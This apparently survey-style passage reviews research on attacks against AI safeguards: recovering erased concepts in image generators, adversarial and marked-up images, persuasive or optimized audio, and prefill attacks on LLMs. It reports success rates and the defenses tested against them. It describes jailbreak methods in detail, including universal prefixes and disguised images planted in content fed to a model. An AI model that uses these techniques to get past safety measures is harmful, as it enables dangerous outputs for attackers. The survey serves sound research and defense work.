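A soft prompt can make a language model write text it never learned, so a learned word might likewise make an image generator depict a concept it never learned. Pham and colleagues ran two experiments to test this.

They first tried textual inversion on four film characters with the ordinary Stable Diffusion 1.4. A search of the training data turned up many pictures of Sonic and Miles Morales, but few or none of Gwen Stacy and Spider-Man 2099. Textual inversion worked much worse for the two rare characters. They then trained two small diffusion models from scratch on handwritten digits, leaving every zero out of one model's training set. That model did worse than the other when they searched for an embedding that would make it draw a zero.

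These are the right controls, and they make it unlikely that the learned words alone produced the images. But Pham and colleagues present the results as sample pictures, without success rates, so we can't tell how much of the 60.1% for ESD came from the embedding itself. An ideal experiment would use the same attack and classifier to compare a model with churches erased to one that had never seen a church.

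### Starting from a picture instead of noise

An attacker can also choose the starting latent. Stable Diffusion can remove noise by a deterministic rule, which software can run approximately backward to turn a finished picture into a noisy latent. Denoising that latent roughly reproduces the original picture. People use this technique, called latent inversion, to edit photographs by changing the prompt before denoising.

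*M-ErasureBench* (Weng, Liao and colleagues, 2025) compares typed prompts, learned embeddings and inverted latents as inputs to the same erased models. It tests ten kinds of vehicle and animal, erased with ESD, UCE or Receler, which includes adversarial prompts in its training. The table gives the share of pictures in which an object detector found the erased concept.

| Input | ESD | UCE | Receler |
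|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt that names the concept | 26.5% | 18.5% | 15.0% |
| Adversarial prompt | 66.7% | 36.9% | 14.8% |
| Embedding learned on the erased model | 91.1% | 90.4% | 56.0% |
| Embedding learned on the original model | 41.2% | 35.7% | 12.4% |
| The same, with noise added to the example pictures | 74.0% | 54.2% | 15.1% |
| Latent inverted on the erased model, empty prompt | 92.9% | 94.9% | 94.4% |
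| Latent inverted on the original model, empty prompt | 57.3% | 95.2% | 79.0% |

Receler's training made it as resistant to adversarial prompts as to plain ones, and it also resisted embeddings from the original model. But an attacker with Receler's own weights could learn embeddings that worked 56% of the time, and latents defeated it almost completely. Anyone who downloads a generator has access to its weights, and ESD's developers presented erasure as a way to make weights safe to distribute. Weng and colleagues call such access "rarely realistic", which may be true for a hosted generator.

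When an attacker inverted the picture on the original model, naming the erased concept in the prompt made the concept less likely to appear than leaving the prompt empty. The rate fell from 57.3% to 39.5% for ESD, from 95.2% to 34.7% for UCE and from 79.0% to 28.0% for Receler. The input-filtering hypothesis predicts this drop, since the concept's name triggers the suppression.

The rates for latents call for more caution than those for embeddings because each latent comes from a picture that already contains the object, and its 16,384 numbers can hold much of that picture. A high rate therefore shows that the erased model can redraw an airplane the attacker gave it, which is easier than generating one from scratch. Weng and colleagues did not repeat the test on a model that had never learned the objects. Redrawing can still do harm, for example when someone alters a photograph of a real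 person.

Weng and colleagues also built a partial repair, called IRECE, that works during generation. Partway through denoising, it uses cross-attention to find the region of the picture that best matches the erased concept's name. It marks this region with a mask $M$, which is 1 inside the region and 0 elsewhere, and replaces the latent there with fresh noise $\xi$:

$$z_t^* = (1 - M) \odot z_t + M \odot \xi .$$

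The $\odot$ sign means multiplication position by position. The denoiser then fills the gap, usually with background or another object. For latents inverted on the erased model with an empty prompt, IRECE reduced the reproduction rate from 92.9% to 35.1% for ESD, from 94.9% to 54.5% for UCE and from 94.4% to 42.2% for Receler. Because IRECE leaves the weights unchanged, it protects a hosted service, but someone running the model on a home computer can leave it out, as they could with the original safety checker.

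### Erasing what the model can draw

Many newer methods still define erasure in terms of words. *To Erase, or Not to Erase* (2026) searches for words that bring a concept back and blocks those too, but lists its reliance on vocabulary items and templated prompts as a limitation. *TEA* (2026) edits the text encoder and counts a concept as erased if prompts that used to produce it now rarely do. In the notation of the first section, $X$ contains only prompts.

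Editing the text encoder works well against typed attacks. AdvUnlearn is a method that trains a model against adversarial prompts. Its developers tried editing different parts of Stable Diffusion and got the most robust results from the text encoder, according to *Sparse Autoencoder as a Zero-Shot Classifier for Concept Erasing* (2025). Developers can also move an edited encoder to other generators that use CLIP (Kim and Qi, *A Comprehensive Survey on Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, 2025). But for the same reason, a local user can put the original encoder back, and the denoiser will work with it as before.

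In *VisualErase*, Xiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested AdvUnlearn and other methods with seven attacks. Five search for prompts, one is Concept Inversion, and the last, TINA+, searches for a starting latent without using any text. The table shows how often a classifier recognized Van Gogh's style in the resulting images.

| Method | Prompt that names him | Best of five prompt attacks | Concept Inversion | TINA+ |
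|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (Stable Diffusion 1.4) | 76% | 96% | 60% | 76% |
| ESD | 2% | 32% | 8% | 60% |
| AdvUnlearn | 0% | 2% | 44% | 68% |
| STEREO | 0% | 0% | 4% | 46% |
| VisualErase | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

AdvUnlearn stopped nearly all the prompt attacks, but TINA+ did almost as well against it as against the unaltered model, which makes sense because TINA+ doesn't use the text encoder. STEREO, which alternates between finding adversarial tokens and erasing the concept again, resisted learned embeddings as well but failed against TINA+ nearly half the time. Concept Inversion was much weaker against ESD here than in the object test by Pham and colleagues, so its success depends heavily on the concept and on how researchers measure recovery.

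VisualErase, the method that Xiang and colleagues propose, trains on pairs of pictures. One picture shows the concept, and the other is an edited copy without it, such as a realistic version of a painting in Van Gogh's style. Let $z^{\text{src}}$ and $z^{\text{ref}}$ be their latents. Adding noise to the first gives $z_t^{\text{src}} = \alpha_t z^{\text{src}} + \sigma_t \epsilon$, where $\alpha_t$ and $\sigma_t$ set the proportions of picture and noise at step $t$. If the denoiser predicts noise $\hat\epsilon$, its implied guess at the clean latent is $(z_t^{\text{src}} - \sigma_t \hat\epsilon)/\alpha_t$. Setting this guess equal to $z^{\text{ref}}$ gives the training target:

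$$\hat\epsilon = \frac{z_t^{\text{src}} - \alpha_t z^{\text{ref}}}{\sigma_t}.$$

The denoiser therefore learns to turn a noisy Van Gogh into the realistic version. It is trained both with the caption and with an empty prompt, so the erasure doesn't depend on the concept's name. A separate loss keeps its predictions for the edited copies close to the original model's.

None of the seven attacks succeeded for Van Gogh, and the highest success rates were 8% for Taylor Swift's likeness and 0.1% for nudity. General picture quality stayed close to the original. This is the strongest evidence so far that erasure can hold up against inputs other than text. But the tests covered three concepts on a model from 2022, and the same research group also developed TINA+. None of the seven attacks was designed to defeat VisualErase, whereas adaptive attacks broke most of the text defenses that Nasr and colleagues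 tested. The attacks also didn't change the model's weights, so the results don't show whether a little fine-tuning would restore an erased concept.

Other researchers have also found weaknesses in the starting latent. *Robust Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Models via Simulating Brain Functional Localization* (November 2026) describes an attack called IVO, which obtains a latent by inverting a picture of the erased concept. Changing only the latent could bring the concept back after conventional erasure.

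Erasure methods also don't always carry over to newer generators. *Beautiful Images, Toxic Words* (2025) tried to use ESD to stop Stable Diffusion 3 from writing offensive words in its pictures, and found that ESD either failed to suppress the words or made it harder for the model to write legible text. *Concept Removal for Frontier Image Generative Models* (2026) considers UCE usable on any generator with linear cross-attention projections. MACE is a related method that can erase 100 concepts, but the paper rules it out for generators that build a picture piece by piece because it depends on the denoising schedule.

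### Instructions inside an uploaded picture

Users of a hosted service usually can't send embeddings or latents, but many can upload pictures. Commercial image editors now accept a photograph marked with arrows, circles and handwritten notes, and make the changes the notes describe. A user can therefore put the whole request in the picture and leave the text box empty, so a text filter has nothing to check.

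In *When the Prompt Becomes Visual*, Hou, Sun and colleagues (2026) tested this with 1,054 marked-up pictures in 15 categories of harm, such as removing a copyright watermark. Gemini 3 Pro judged the results. The table shows how often each commercial editor's safeguards failed and how often the editor produced a valid picture that scored at least 4 out of 5 for harmfulness.

| Editor | Attack success rate | Valid and highly harmful |
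|---|---|---|
| GPT Image 1.5 (OpenAI) | 70.3% | 52.0% |
| Nano Banana Pro (Google) | 80.9% | 70.6% |
| Seedream 4.5 (ByteDance) | 94.1% | 83.8% |
| Qwen-Image-Edit, online version (Alibaba) | 97.5% | 73.8% |

When a subset of the same requests was given as text, GPT Image 1.5 and Nano Banana Pro refused most of them. Seedream and Qwen-Image-Edit were vulnerable whether the request came as text or in the picture, so their results provide less evidence about the effect of moving it into the picture. Failure rates also varied widely by category. Nano Banana Pro's safeguards failed in 30.8% of cases in one category and in every case in several others.

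Some of these editors use a vision-language model instead of a text-only encoder. In Qwen-Image-Edit, this model reads the picture and the text together and passes its embeddings to the component that generates the image. Hou and colleagues built a defense on this that needs no training. Before editing begins, they add a written question asking the vision-language model whether the result would be safe, appropriate and legal. The check adds very little computation because the model has already processed the picture and can reuse its KV cache.

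On a local copy of Qwen-Image-Edit with no other safeguards, the defense lowered the attack success rate from 100% to 66.9%. In one category only 8.1% of the attacks still worked, but in another all of them did. The check receives everything the editor receives, so the remaining failures come from the model's judgment. It may have misread the markings, or interpreted the request correctly but not classified it as harmful.

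## Images and sound as inputs to language models

Many chatbots accept pictures and recorded speech. An encoder turns these inputs into embeddings, so someone who uploads a picture can adjust the model's input much more finely than someone who types. They don't need the model's weights or access to a server that accepts embeddings to do this.

### How a picture or recording reaches the model

Developers often build a vision-language model from two existing parts, a language model and a vision encoder such as CLIP. They add a projection, which converts the encoder's output into vectors of the same length as the language model's embeddings. The reply $Y$ to a picture $x^i$ and a text $x^t$ is then

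$$Y = f\big([\,W \cdot I(x^i),\; T(x^t)\,]\big),$$

where $I$ is the vision encoder, $W$ the projection, $T$ the step that turns text into embeddings and $f$ the language model. The projected vectors don't have to match any token in the vocabulary, so a picture can work like a soft prompt.

The user can't choose these vectors freely, because they must come from a picture, but the number of possible pictures is enormous. Qi, Henderson and colleagues (2023) counted them in *Visual Adversarial Examples Jailbreak Aligned Large Language Models* for MiniGPT-4, an early open-weight model in which a picture of 224 by 224 pixels takes up 32 positions. Each pixel has three color values with 256 levels each, so there are about $10^{362{,}507}$ possible pictures. A vocabulary of 10,000 words allows only $10^{128}$ texts of 32 words. Color values also change in small steps, so an attacker who has the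 weights can search the possible pictures with gradients.

*Now You Hear Me* (Yu, Jin and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two designs for systems that accept speech. A cascaded system transcribes the recording and passes only the transcript to the language model. An end-to-end system turns the sound into embeddings, which preserve the speaker's tone, rhythm and emphasis.

Safeguards can fail on images and sound in two ways. An attacker may optimize tiny changes to the pixels or waveform until the model complies, which requires gradients from the target model or a similar one. But if the model's safety training used only text, a photograph of a written request or a recording in a persuasive voice may be enough.

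### Optimizing the pixels

Carlini, Nasr and colleagues (2023), in *Are aligned neural networks adversarially aligned?*, first tried to make chat models produce a toxic phrase using only text. They used two published search methods that could choose up to 30 tokens. On Vicuna, an open-weight model fine-tuned to avoid toxic language, the better method succeeded in at most 8% of attempts.

The search's failure to find a working attack on Vicuna could mean that Vicuna was robust or that the search was poor. To find out, Carlini and colleagues made a set of test problems for GPT-2, an older model, and used brute force to confirm that each had a solution. The better search method solved only 11.1% of them, and 30.6% when it could use ten times as many tokens. Its failure on Vicuna was therefore weak evidence that Vicuna was safe.

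Carlini and colleagues attacked three systems that accept images: MiniGPT-4, LLaVA and LLaMA-Adapter. They started from a picture of random noise and followed the gradient for up to 500 steps, aiming to make the model begin its reply with a chosen phrase. This worked every time, and the changes to the picture were small. The test was easy to pass, since a reply counted as toxic if it contained the phrase anywhere. They conjectured that a better text search could do similar damage, and GCG's later success against text-only models supports this.

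Qi and colleagues wanted a single picture that would work for many different requests. They collected 66 derogatory sentences $y_1, \dots, y_{66}$ and searched for the picture that made the model most likely to write them:

$$x_{\text{adv}} = \arg\min_{x} \sum_{i=1}^{66} -\ln p(y_i \mid x).$$

The researchers optimized a picture without using any harmful requests. In some versions, they started with a photograph of a panda and could change each color value only by a limited amount. For comparison, they also optimized a text of 32 tokens. They then paired the picture with 40 harmful instructions, generated ten replies to each with MiniGPT-4, and checked by hand how often the model complied.

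| Input added to the request | Attacks on a group | Disinformation | Violence and crime | Hostility to humanity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary picture | 26.2% | 48.9% | 50.1% | 20.0% |
| Optimized picture, at most 16 of 255 levels per value | 61.5% | 58.9% | 80.0% | 50.0% |
| Optimized picture, no limit | 78.5% | 91.1% | 84.0% | 63.3% |
| Optimized text | 58.5% | 68.9% | 24.0% | 26.7% |

The 66 sentences insulted two groups of people and humanity in general, but the picture also made MiniGPT-4 more willing to write disinformation and help with violence. Qi and colleagues compare this to prompt tuning, in which a developer adapts a model to a new task by optimizing its input instead of its weights. A few examples of bad behavior seem to have been enough to make the model behave worse in general. However, the model was already poorly protected, as it complied with about half of the violent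 requests when given an ordinary picture.

The text attack was weaker even though it used about 12 times as much computation. Qi and colleagues caution that a better text search might narrow the gap.

### Transfer to other models and purification

An attacker who can't get gradients from a closed model can optimize a picture on an open one and hope it also works on the closed one. Qi and colleagues tested this kind of transfer between three open models by measuring how often each wrote a toxic continuation of a provocative text. A picture made for MiniGPT-4 raised the rate on InstructBLIP from 34.2% to 57.5%, almost as much as a picture made for InstructBLIP itself (61.3%). Both models use Vicuna and the same type of vision encoder. On a version of LLaVA that uses Llama 2, the MiniGPT-4 picture raised the rate only from 9.2% to 17.9%, compared with 52.3% for a picture made for that model.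 The rates with pictures are for the most effective of several pictures in each case.

Qi and colleagues also tested a defense called DiffPure, which adds noise to an uploaded picture and then uses an image generator to remove it. This is meant to destroy the attacker's fine adjustments while keeping the visible content. When the attack on MiniGPT-4 had no limit on how much it could change the picture, DiffPure reduced the share of toxic replies from 66.0% to between 31.0% and 33.8%, about the same as for an ordinary picture. It was less reliable against the smallest perturbation, where the rate fell from 53.6% to between 37.5% and 49.8%, depending on the amount of noise. Qi and colleagues warn that an attack designed with DiffPure in mind might do better. The defense also isn't meant to remove a legible request from the picture.

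### Attacking through the encoder alone

Many vision-language models use a publicly available encoder without changing it. *Jailbreak in pieces* (Shayegani, Dong and Abu-Ghazaleh, 2023) showed that an attacker who has this encoder may not need the language model's weights.

Their attack splits a harmful request in two. The typed part is a vague question about how to make or use some unnamed things, and a picture supplies the forbidden subject. To disguise the picture, the attacker starts with a harmless one and adjusts its pixels until the encoder gives nearly the same output for both:

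$$\hat{x} = \arg\min_{x} \big\lVert I(x) - H_{\text{harm}} \big\rVert_2,$$

where $H_{\text{harm}}$ is the encoder's output for the forbidden picture. The search takes 10 to 15 minutes on a modest graphics processor. The finished picture looks harmless to a person, but the language model can't distinguish it from the forbidden one because it receives only the encoder's output.

Three people judged the replies in eight categories of harm, without seeing the inputs. When the target picture showed both the forbidden subject and its name in writing, the attack succeeded 87.0% of the time on LLaVA and 63.3% on LLaMA-Adapter V2. LLaMA-Adapter V2 may have resisted the attack more often only because it was worse at understanding images.

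The attack succeeded less than 1% of the time when its target was CLIP's embedding of the written words alone. CLIP is trained on matched pairs of pictures and text, but it puts the two in separate regions of its embedding space. Shayegani and colleagues suspect that a picture pushed toward the text region no longer resembles any real picture to the model.

This attack exploits both weaknesses. The language model answers because the forbidden subject is presented as an image, and the optimized pixels serve only to hide that subject from people and filters. A filter that used the same encoder might still catch the disguised picture, because the picture's embedding would be close to that of the forbidden image.

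An attacker can also plant such a picture where someone else will give it to a model. In another test, the user asked for an ordinary piece of writing, such as a cover letter, and the picture caused the model to include the attacker's content. With the most effective type of target, this worked 81% of the time on LLaVA and 42% on LLaMA-Adapter V2. Shayegani and colleagues also found that two commercial chatbots of the time, Google Bard and Microsoft Bing, followed instructions written in pictures. Bing often ended the conversation when they typed the same instruction instead.

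### Does safety training on text carry over to pictures?

All of a vision-language model's inputs eventually pass through the language model, so training that part on text might protect it against pictures too. Chakraborty, Shayegani and colleagues (2024), in *Cross-Modal Safety Alignment*, tested this on two versions of LLaVA. They call their method textual unlearning, although it suppresses harmful replies in general and not particular facts. It minimizes

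$$\mathcal{L} = -0.5\,\ell_{\text{harm}} + \ell_{\text{refuse}} + \ell_{\text{normal}}.$$

The first term makes harmful replies less likely, the second makes refusals more likely, and the third keeps answers to ordinary questions close to the original model's. The training data contained no images, and the vision encoder and projection stayed the same.

The table gives results for LLaVA-1.5, with Llama Guard judging the replies. The attacks come from two collections, the one in *Jailbreak in pieces* and JailBreakV, which combines text and images in many ways. FigStep, one of the training sets, is a small collection of harmful requests written inside pictures.

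| Safety training | *Jailbreak in pieces* succeeds | JailBreakV succeeds | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|
| None added | 75.7% | 37.5% | – |
| Unlearning on text | 7.5% | 1.8% | 2.2 hours |
| Unlearning on FigStep | 28.5% | 21.0% | 14.7 hours |
| Refusal training on JailBreakV | 7.9% | 6.8% | 14.3 hours |

Refusals learned from text carried over well to image inputs. Chakraborty and colleagues conclude that adding pictures to the training data brings no benefit and makes training take about six times as long. Their results support a narrower conclusion, because the text data also covered more kinds of harm than FigStep did. Refusal training on JailBreakV, which is more varied, worked almost as well as unlearning on text, although one of the two tests used examples from JailBreakV itself.

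In *One Modality to Forget Them All*, Balaji, Ren and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment on three models that connect the image encoder to the language model in different ways. LLaVA projects the encoder's output directly into the language model's input, while InstructBLIP first compresses the picture into 32 vectors. IDEFICS feeds information from the picture into the language model's layers through cross-attention. After the three models underwent unlearning on text, Llama Guard rated fewer than 0.5% of each model's replies to FigStep pictures as harmful.

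The protection was weaker against 90 new pictures of written requests that the researchers made in 11 styles, including role-play, disguised wording and other languages. These recovered up to 58–69% of the harmful behaviors that training had suppressed. However, the paper also reports a rate of 19.2% before its proposed repair, so the size of the failure is unclear. The paper's two measures of harm often give different results. In one test on LLaVA, 40.3% of replies lacked a standard refusal phrase, but Llama Guard classified only 13.9% as harmful. Some of the new styles also changed the wording of the request, so they might have worked as typed text too.

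Training on pictures carried over less well to text. After LLaVA, IDEFICS and InstructBLIP underwent unlearning on harmful image prompts, Llama Guard still classified their replies to typed requests as harmful 13.9%, 9.7% and 2.8% of the time, respectively. Balaji and colleagues propose a repair, CrossInf, which uses a small sample of the other kind of input to find the parts of the model that most affect how it handles that input, and then trains only those parts. CrossInf reduced the three rates to 1.4%, 0% and 0%, and the success rate of the new pictures containing written requests to nearly zero.

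### Forgetting a name but not a face

Particular facts are harder to remove than a general willingness to help with harm. In *Does Forgetting Transfer Across Modalities?*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) tried to make vision-language models forget facts about 250 people, places, films and other subjects that the models already recognized by both name and picture. They trained one copy on passages that named the subject and another on the same passages with a picture in place of the name. They then asked both copies the same questions, both with the name and with a picture that wasn't used in training.

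The table shows the share of questions about the forgotten subjects that Qwen3-VL-8B, an open-weight model, answered correctly. It covers the method that removed the most knowledge.

| Unlearning used | Question names the subject | Question shows the subject |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (original model) | 85.1% | 82.6% |
| Names | 49.8% | 71.0% |
| Pictures | 62.9% | 45.2% |

Training on names reduced accuracy by 35.3 percentage points when the question gave a name but by only 11.6 points when it showed a picture. In one example, a copy trained on text replied that it did not know where Taylor Swift was born, but it named the town when shown her picture. When training and questions both used names, the training also reduced accuracy on related subjects that the model was meant to retain, from 82.3% to 67.4%.

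Liu and colleagues found that forgetting carried over better from pictures to names than from names to pictures. Balaji and colleagues found the opposite for harmful requests. This may be because a harmful reply is recognizable from its own words, so the model can learn to avoid it however the request arrives. Someone's birthplace is not harmful in itself, so the model has to learn which subject to withhold information about. If it learns to react to a name, a picture may not cause the same reaction, much as image generators could still draw an erased concept when the prompt didn't name it.

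How a model learned a fact also seems to affect how well the fact can be removed. *Quantifying Cross-Modality Memorization in Vision-Language Models* (2025) taught some models facts through images and then tried to remove those facts using written descriptions. Accuracy fell on questions with descriptions but hardly at all on questions with images. A developer who wants to delete a fact may therefore need to know what kind of data it came from, which is difficult to determine for a model trained on much of the internet.

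### Moderating speech by transcript

OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card* (2024) describes how the company moderated a model that accepts and produces speech. OpenAI transcribed the user's speech and the model's spoken reply, ran its existing text moderation model on both transcripts, and blocked the reply if either appeared harmful.

OpenAI also tested whether refusals carried over to speech. It converted its written safety tests to audio with a speech synthesizer and ran a text classifier on transcripts of the replies. The model scored 0.95 on text and 0.93 on audio for avoiding unsafe replies, and 0.81 on text and 0.82 on audio for not refusing harmless requests. These are good results for the same words spoken aloud, but the tests don't cover what a speaker can add with tone of voice.

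A filter that reads only transcripts gets the same input from any two recordings with the same words. *The Model Hears You* (2025) used recordings of 12 sentences with emotionally neutral wording, so only the voice shows whether the speaker is happy or angry. If a provider wants to stop a model from judging employees' emotions, a transcript of such a recording won't show the emotion in the voice. A transcript of the request or the reply might still help, since either could mention the emotion.

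The same gap matters for optimized sound. In *Audio Jailbreaks in Large Audio-Language Models*, Feng, Liang and colleagues (2026) review attacks that alter the waveform too slightly for people to notice, and others that hide the changes in natural background noise. Most of these leave the transcript unchanged, so a transcript filter can still block a request whose words are plainly harmful. But some attacks embed a harmful request in a harmless recording, and the filter may then receive only the harmless words.

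Developers can add random noise to a recording to disrupt an attacker's changes, much as DiffPure does with pictures. They can also train the model on recordings optimized to attack it, or adjust its activations while it runs. This training requires a lot of data and computation, according to the review.

### Stories and persuasive voices

Yu and colleagues tested spoken attacks in which the words were audible. They took an existing text jailbreak that puts a harmful request inside a nested story and had a speech synthesizer read it in five styles drawn from research on persuasion, such as commanding or friendly. They played the recordings to GPT-4o Realtime, Gemini 2.0 Flash and the open-weight Qwen2.5-Omni, and used GPT-4o to judge the replies. The table gives attack success rates on AdvBench.

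| How the story is delivered | GPT-4o Realtime | Gemini 2.0 Flash | Qwen2.5-Omni |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typed | 44.4% | 86.1% | 98.8% |
| Read in a neutral voice | 48.6% | 88.0% | 80.3% |
| Read in the most effective style | 57.9% | 88.7% | 84.6% |

The effect of tone is clearest on GPT-4o Realtime. Across three collections of requests, every style succeeded more often on average than the neutral voice, at 53.6% to 56.7% compared with 48.1%. On Gemini, the styles averaged 84.8% to 89.3%, with some above the neutral voice's 87.3% and others below it. The result for Qwen is uncertain because the paper gives the neutral voice's rate as 80.3% in one place and 56.2% in another. Speech worked less well than text on Qwen mainly because the model often broke off or repeated itself. Only 13.1% of the failed attempts were refusals.

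The paper's headline success rate, 98.26% on Gemini, comes from a different attack that rewrites each request over 30 rounds and keeps the most effective voice style each time. The same attack succeeded 89.61% of the time with a standard voice, so the styles added only 8.65 percentage points.

Tone had very little effect without the story. When the synthesizer read plain harmful requests in an urgent voice instead of a neutral one, the success rate rose from 1.0% to 1.6% on GPT-4o Realtime and from 4.3% to 5.6% on Gemini. A transcript contains the whole story, so a better text classifier could block many of these attacks, although it would miss whatever the voice adds.

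Yu and colleagues also had people record 20 of the stories. On GPT-4o, 50% of the typed versions worked, compared with 45% of the recordings in a plain voice and 55% of those in a commanding voice. With only 20 stories, the result for each voice differs from the typed result by a single request.

### Trying many voices

Feng and colleagues compared several audio attacks on ten open-weight models, using 100 harmful requests in synthetic speech. Two of the attacks used 20 versions of each request and succeeded if any version worked. One varied the speaker's accent, emotion, age, gender, speed and language, while the other altered the sound with effects such as echo, noise or a change of pitch. The researchers also tested VoiceShield, a classifier that screens recordings before the model receives them, and a system prompt with an instruction to be careful.

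| Attack | No defense | VoiceShield | Defensive prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain request | 7.1% | 4.4% | 0.3% |
| Explicit jailbreak, read aloud | 17.6% | 0.4% | 7.3% |
| Request inside a story | 37.6% | 16.2% | 9.7% |
| Request hidden among harmless material | 16.5% | 15.2% | 9.3% |
| Best of 20 voices | 45.8% | 44.1% | 9.8% |
| Best of 20 sound effects | 22.3% | 18.9% | 2.2% |
| *Harmless requests refused, without an attack* | 17.1% | 30.7% | 46.1% |

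Repetition probably explains some of the 20-voice attack's success. If each try had an independent 7.1% chance of working, 20 tries would succeed 77% of the time, which is more than the attack achieved. But the sound-effect attack also had 20 tries and did only half as well, so changing the voice seems to matter too. The voice attack could also change the language, so a transcript would show some of the differences between versions.

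VoiceShield stopped nearly all the explicit jailbreaks but hardly affected the search over voices. The defensive prompt worked much better against that search, but models given that prompt refused almost half of the harmless requests. Preparing and running the search over voices took about 75 seconds per request, compared with 12 seconds for a story and 3 seconds for a plain request.

These rates may not apply to commercial voice assistants, which can add transcript filters and other checks around the model. Feng and colleagues did not test any closed systems. Yu and colleagues attacked two closed models, but both date from 2024, and the recordings relied on wording and delivery instead of finely optimized sound. Qi and colleagues measured whether optimized pictures transfer between models, but only among open models from 2023, and transfer was much weaker when the models had different components.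 None of these experiments shows how often an optimized picture or recording would work on a current closed model.

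## Prewritten answers and transferred model state

Pictures, recordings and soft prompts change the input a model processes before it starts to reply. An answer prefix leaves the request unchanged and supplies the first words of the reply. An attacker who can write to the KV cache can replace the model's stored representation of the request.

### Why a model continues what it seems to have said

A chat model keeps no separate record of which tokens it generated, and it can identify its own words only by their position after the marker that opens its turn. If someone else inserts text there, the model processes it as it would its own. The model can still refuse later in the turn, but it can't delete the inserted text, because generation only adds tokens to the end.

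For a request $x$, the probability of a reply with tokens $y_1, \dots, y_m$ is

$$P(y \mid x) = \prod_{t=1}^{m} P(y_t \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1}).$$

A prefix of $k$ tokens removes the first $k$ factors from the product, since the model no longer chooses those tokens. Suppose refusal training has reduced the chance of an agreeable opening to 1 in 1,000, but the model still gives a harmful answer 90% of the time after one. A direct request then gets a harmful answer 0.09% of the time, and a request with the opening already written gets one 90% of the time.

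### Refusal training mostly changes the first few tokens

Real models are much like this example. In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) compared chat models with the base models they were trained from. They measured how much the models' next-token probabilities differed at each point in the same harmful answers, and found most of the difference in the first few tokens. Base models also became much safer when the researchers began the models' replies with a few words of refusal. Much of what the chat models learned from refusal training was therefore how to begin a reply.

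This follows from the training data, in which a harmful request is typically followed by a reply that refuses from its first word. Few of the replies start to help and then stop, so the model gets little training in stopping partway.

Qi, Panda and colleagues added that practice by training a model on replies that begin with part of a harmful answer and then switch to a refusal. This made the model more resistant to prefixes and to several other attacks. Circuit breakers, described earlier, have a similar aim, but adaptive attacks later defeated them.

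### Tests on fifty open-weight models

In *Exposing the Systematic Vulnerability of Open-Weight Models to Prefill Attacks* (2026), Struppek, Gleave and Pelrine of FAR.AI, a non-profit research institute, tested 50 recent open-weight models from six developers against 23 strategies for writing a prefix. A language model modified to remove its refusals wrote most of the prefixes, with five versions per strategy for each request. The main test set, ClearHarm, has 179 requests, mostly about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Two classifiers judged each reply without seeing the prefix, and an attack counted as successful only if both rated the reply as substantial help.

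Each request therefore had 115 chances to succeed. To account for this, Struppek and colleagues also sent every request 115 times without a prefix. DeepSeek-R1 still gave at least one harmful answer to 83% of the requests, which left little room for prefixes to raise the rate. Kimi K2 Thinking and Qwen3-Next refused far more consistently.

When given prefixes, nearly every model answered close to 100% of the requests at least once. The best single strategy succeeded on 74% of requests for GLM-4.7 and on more than 90% for several other models, including Kimi K2 Thinking. Larger models were generally no more resistant than smaller ones from the same family, and in one family they were less resistant.

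Averaged over six recent models, the most effective prefix strategy worked 73.7% of the time, while a generic statement of agreement worked 19.6%. Mentioning the subject of the request raised the latter's success rate to 47.1%. This suggests that recent training has made models less sensitive to the simplest prefixes, but not to more elaborate ones.

### Partial resistance in reasoning models

Reasoning models write out a chain of thought before the final answer, so an attacker can place the prefix in either part. Qwen3-Next Thinking resisted prefixes in its reasoning better than most models did. The best general strategy succeeded on about 32% of requests, and all 23 strategies together reached 75%. A prefix that imitated the model's style of reasoning raised the success rate to 54.8%, and cutting the reasoning short afterward raised it to 83.8%.

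OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b was even more resistant. When the researchers put prefixes in its reasoning, only 25% of the requests succeeded with at least one prefix. The model usually explained why the request was not allowed and then refused. But when the researchers skipped the reasoning and prefilled the final answer, at least 99% succeeded. The model seems to have relied on its reasoning to recover from the prefixes.

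Skipping the reasoning also made the model less capable. Almost all of the strategies lowered its score on MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems, by between 10 and 54 percentage points from 96.2%. An attacker can preserve more of the model's capability by using a tailored prefix that keeps the reasoning, which succeeded on 92.2% of the harmful requests and lowered the mathematics score by only 4.8 points.

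Several other reasoning models put most of the harmful material in their reasoning and then refused in the final answer. Struppek and colleagues counted these cases as successful attacks, which is right when attackers run the model on their own hardware and can read everything it writes. But a hosted service that hides the reasoning would also hide the harmful material in it.

The study relied on automatic judges and did not check whether the harmful answers were correct. Its requests also needed more factual knowledge than reasoning, so the results may differ for harder technical problems.

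Anyone who has a model's weights can edit them to remove its refusals, but a prefix attack requires no change to the model and is sometimes the better attack. The researchers compared answers from successful prefix attacks with answers from edited copies of three models, using GPT-5.2 to judge which were clearer and more complete. The prefix attack won 86.9% of comparisons for gpt-oss-120b, while the edited copies won 85.8% and 92.2% for the two Qwen3-Next models.

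### One prefix for every request

Most prefixes in the February study were written for a particular request, which takes some effort. In November, FAR.AI tested whether one prefix would work for all requests to Kimi K3.1 Pro, a newer model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. *A few lines of text bypass Kimi K3.1 Pro's safeguards* (Struppek, Ceballo and Pelrine, 2026) reports that the model complied with 0.3% of direct requests for help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. With the same short prefix every time, it gave harmful help on up to 99.4% of requests.

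The first figure alone would make the model look very safe. Once someone has published a fixed prefix, other attackers can copy it without any skill.

Moonshot AI's *Kimi-K3.1-Pro* page on Hugging Face offers the weights for download, and no one can recall downloaded copies. But the model has 2.8 trillion parameters, which take up 2.8 terabytes even at one byte each. Few people own hardware that can run it, so most would have to use someone else's server, where the operator decides whether to accept a prewritten start to the model's answer.

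### Servers that refuse prewritten answers

A server can easily block prewritten answers by checking that the last message in a request comes from the user, then adding its own marker to open the model's turn. The model then has to choose its own first token, where refusal training is strongest.

Providers differ on whether to accept prefixes. As the first section described, Anthropic now returns an error for them on at least one recent model. Kien Do, a developer at the security company Trend Micro, quotes an OpenAI engineer who told customers that the company had no plans to allow prefixes, although the engineer would have liked to offer the feature. DeepSeek still accepted them in May 2026. In *Security Stress Test*, Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine (2026) attacked DeepSeek-V4-Pro through DeepSeek's official service. The model refused every direct request, but a prefix attack succeeded 99.6%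 of the time.

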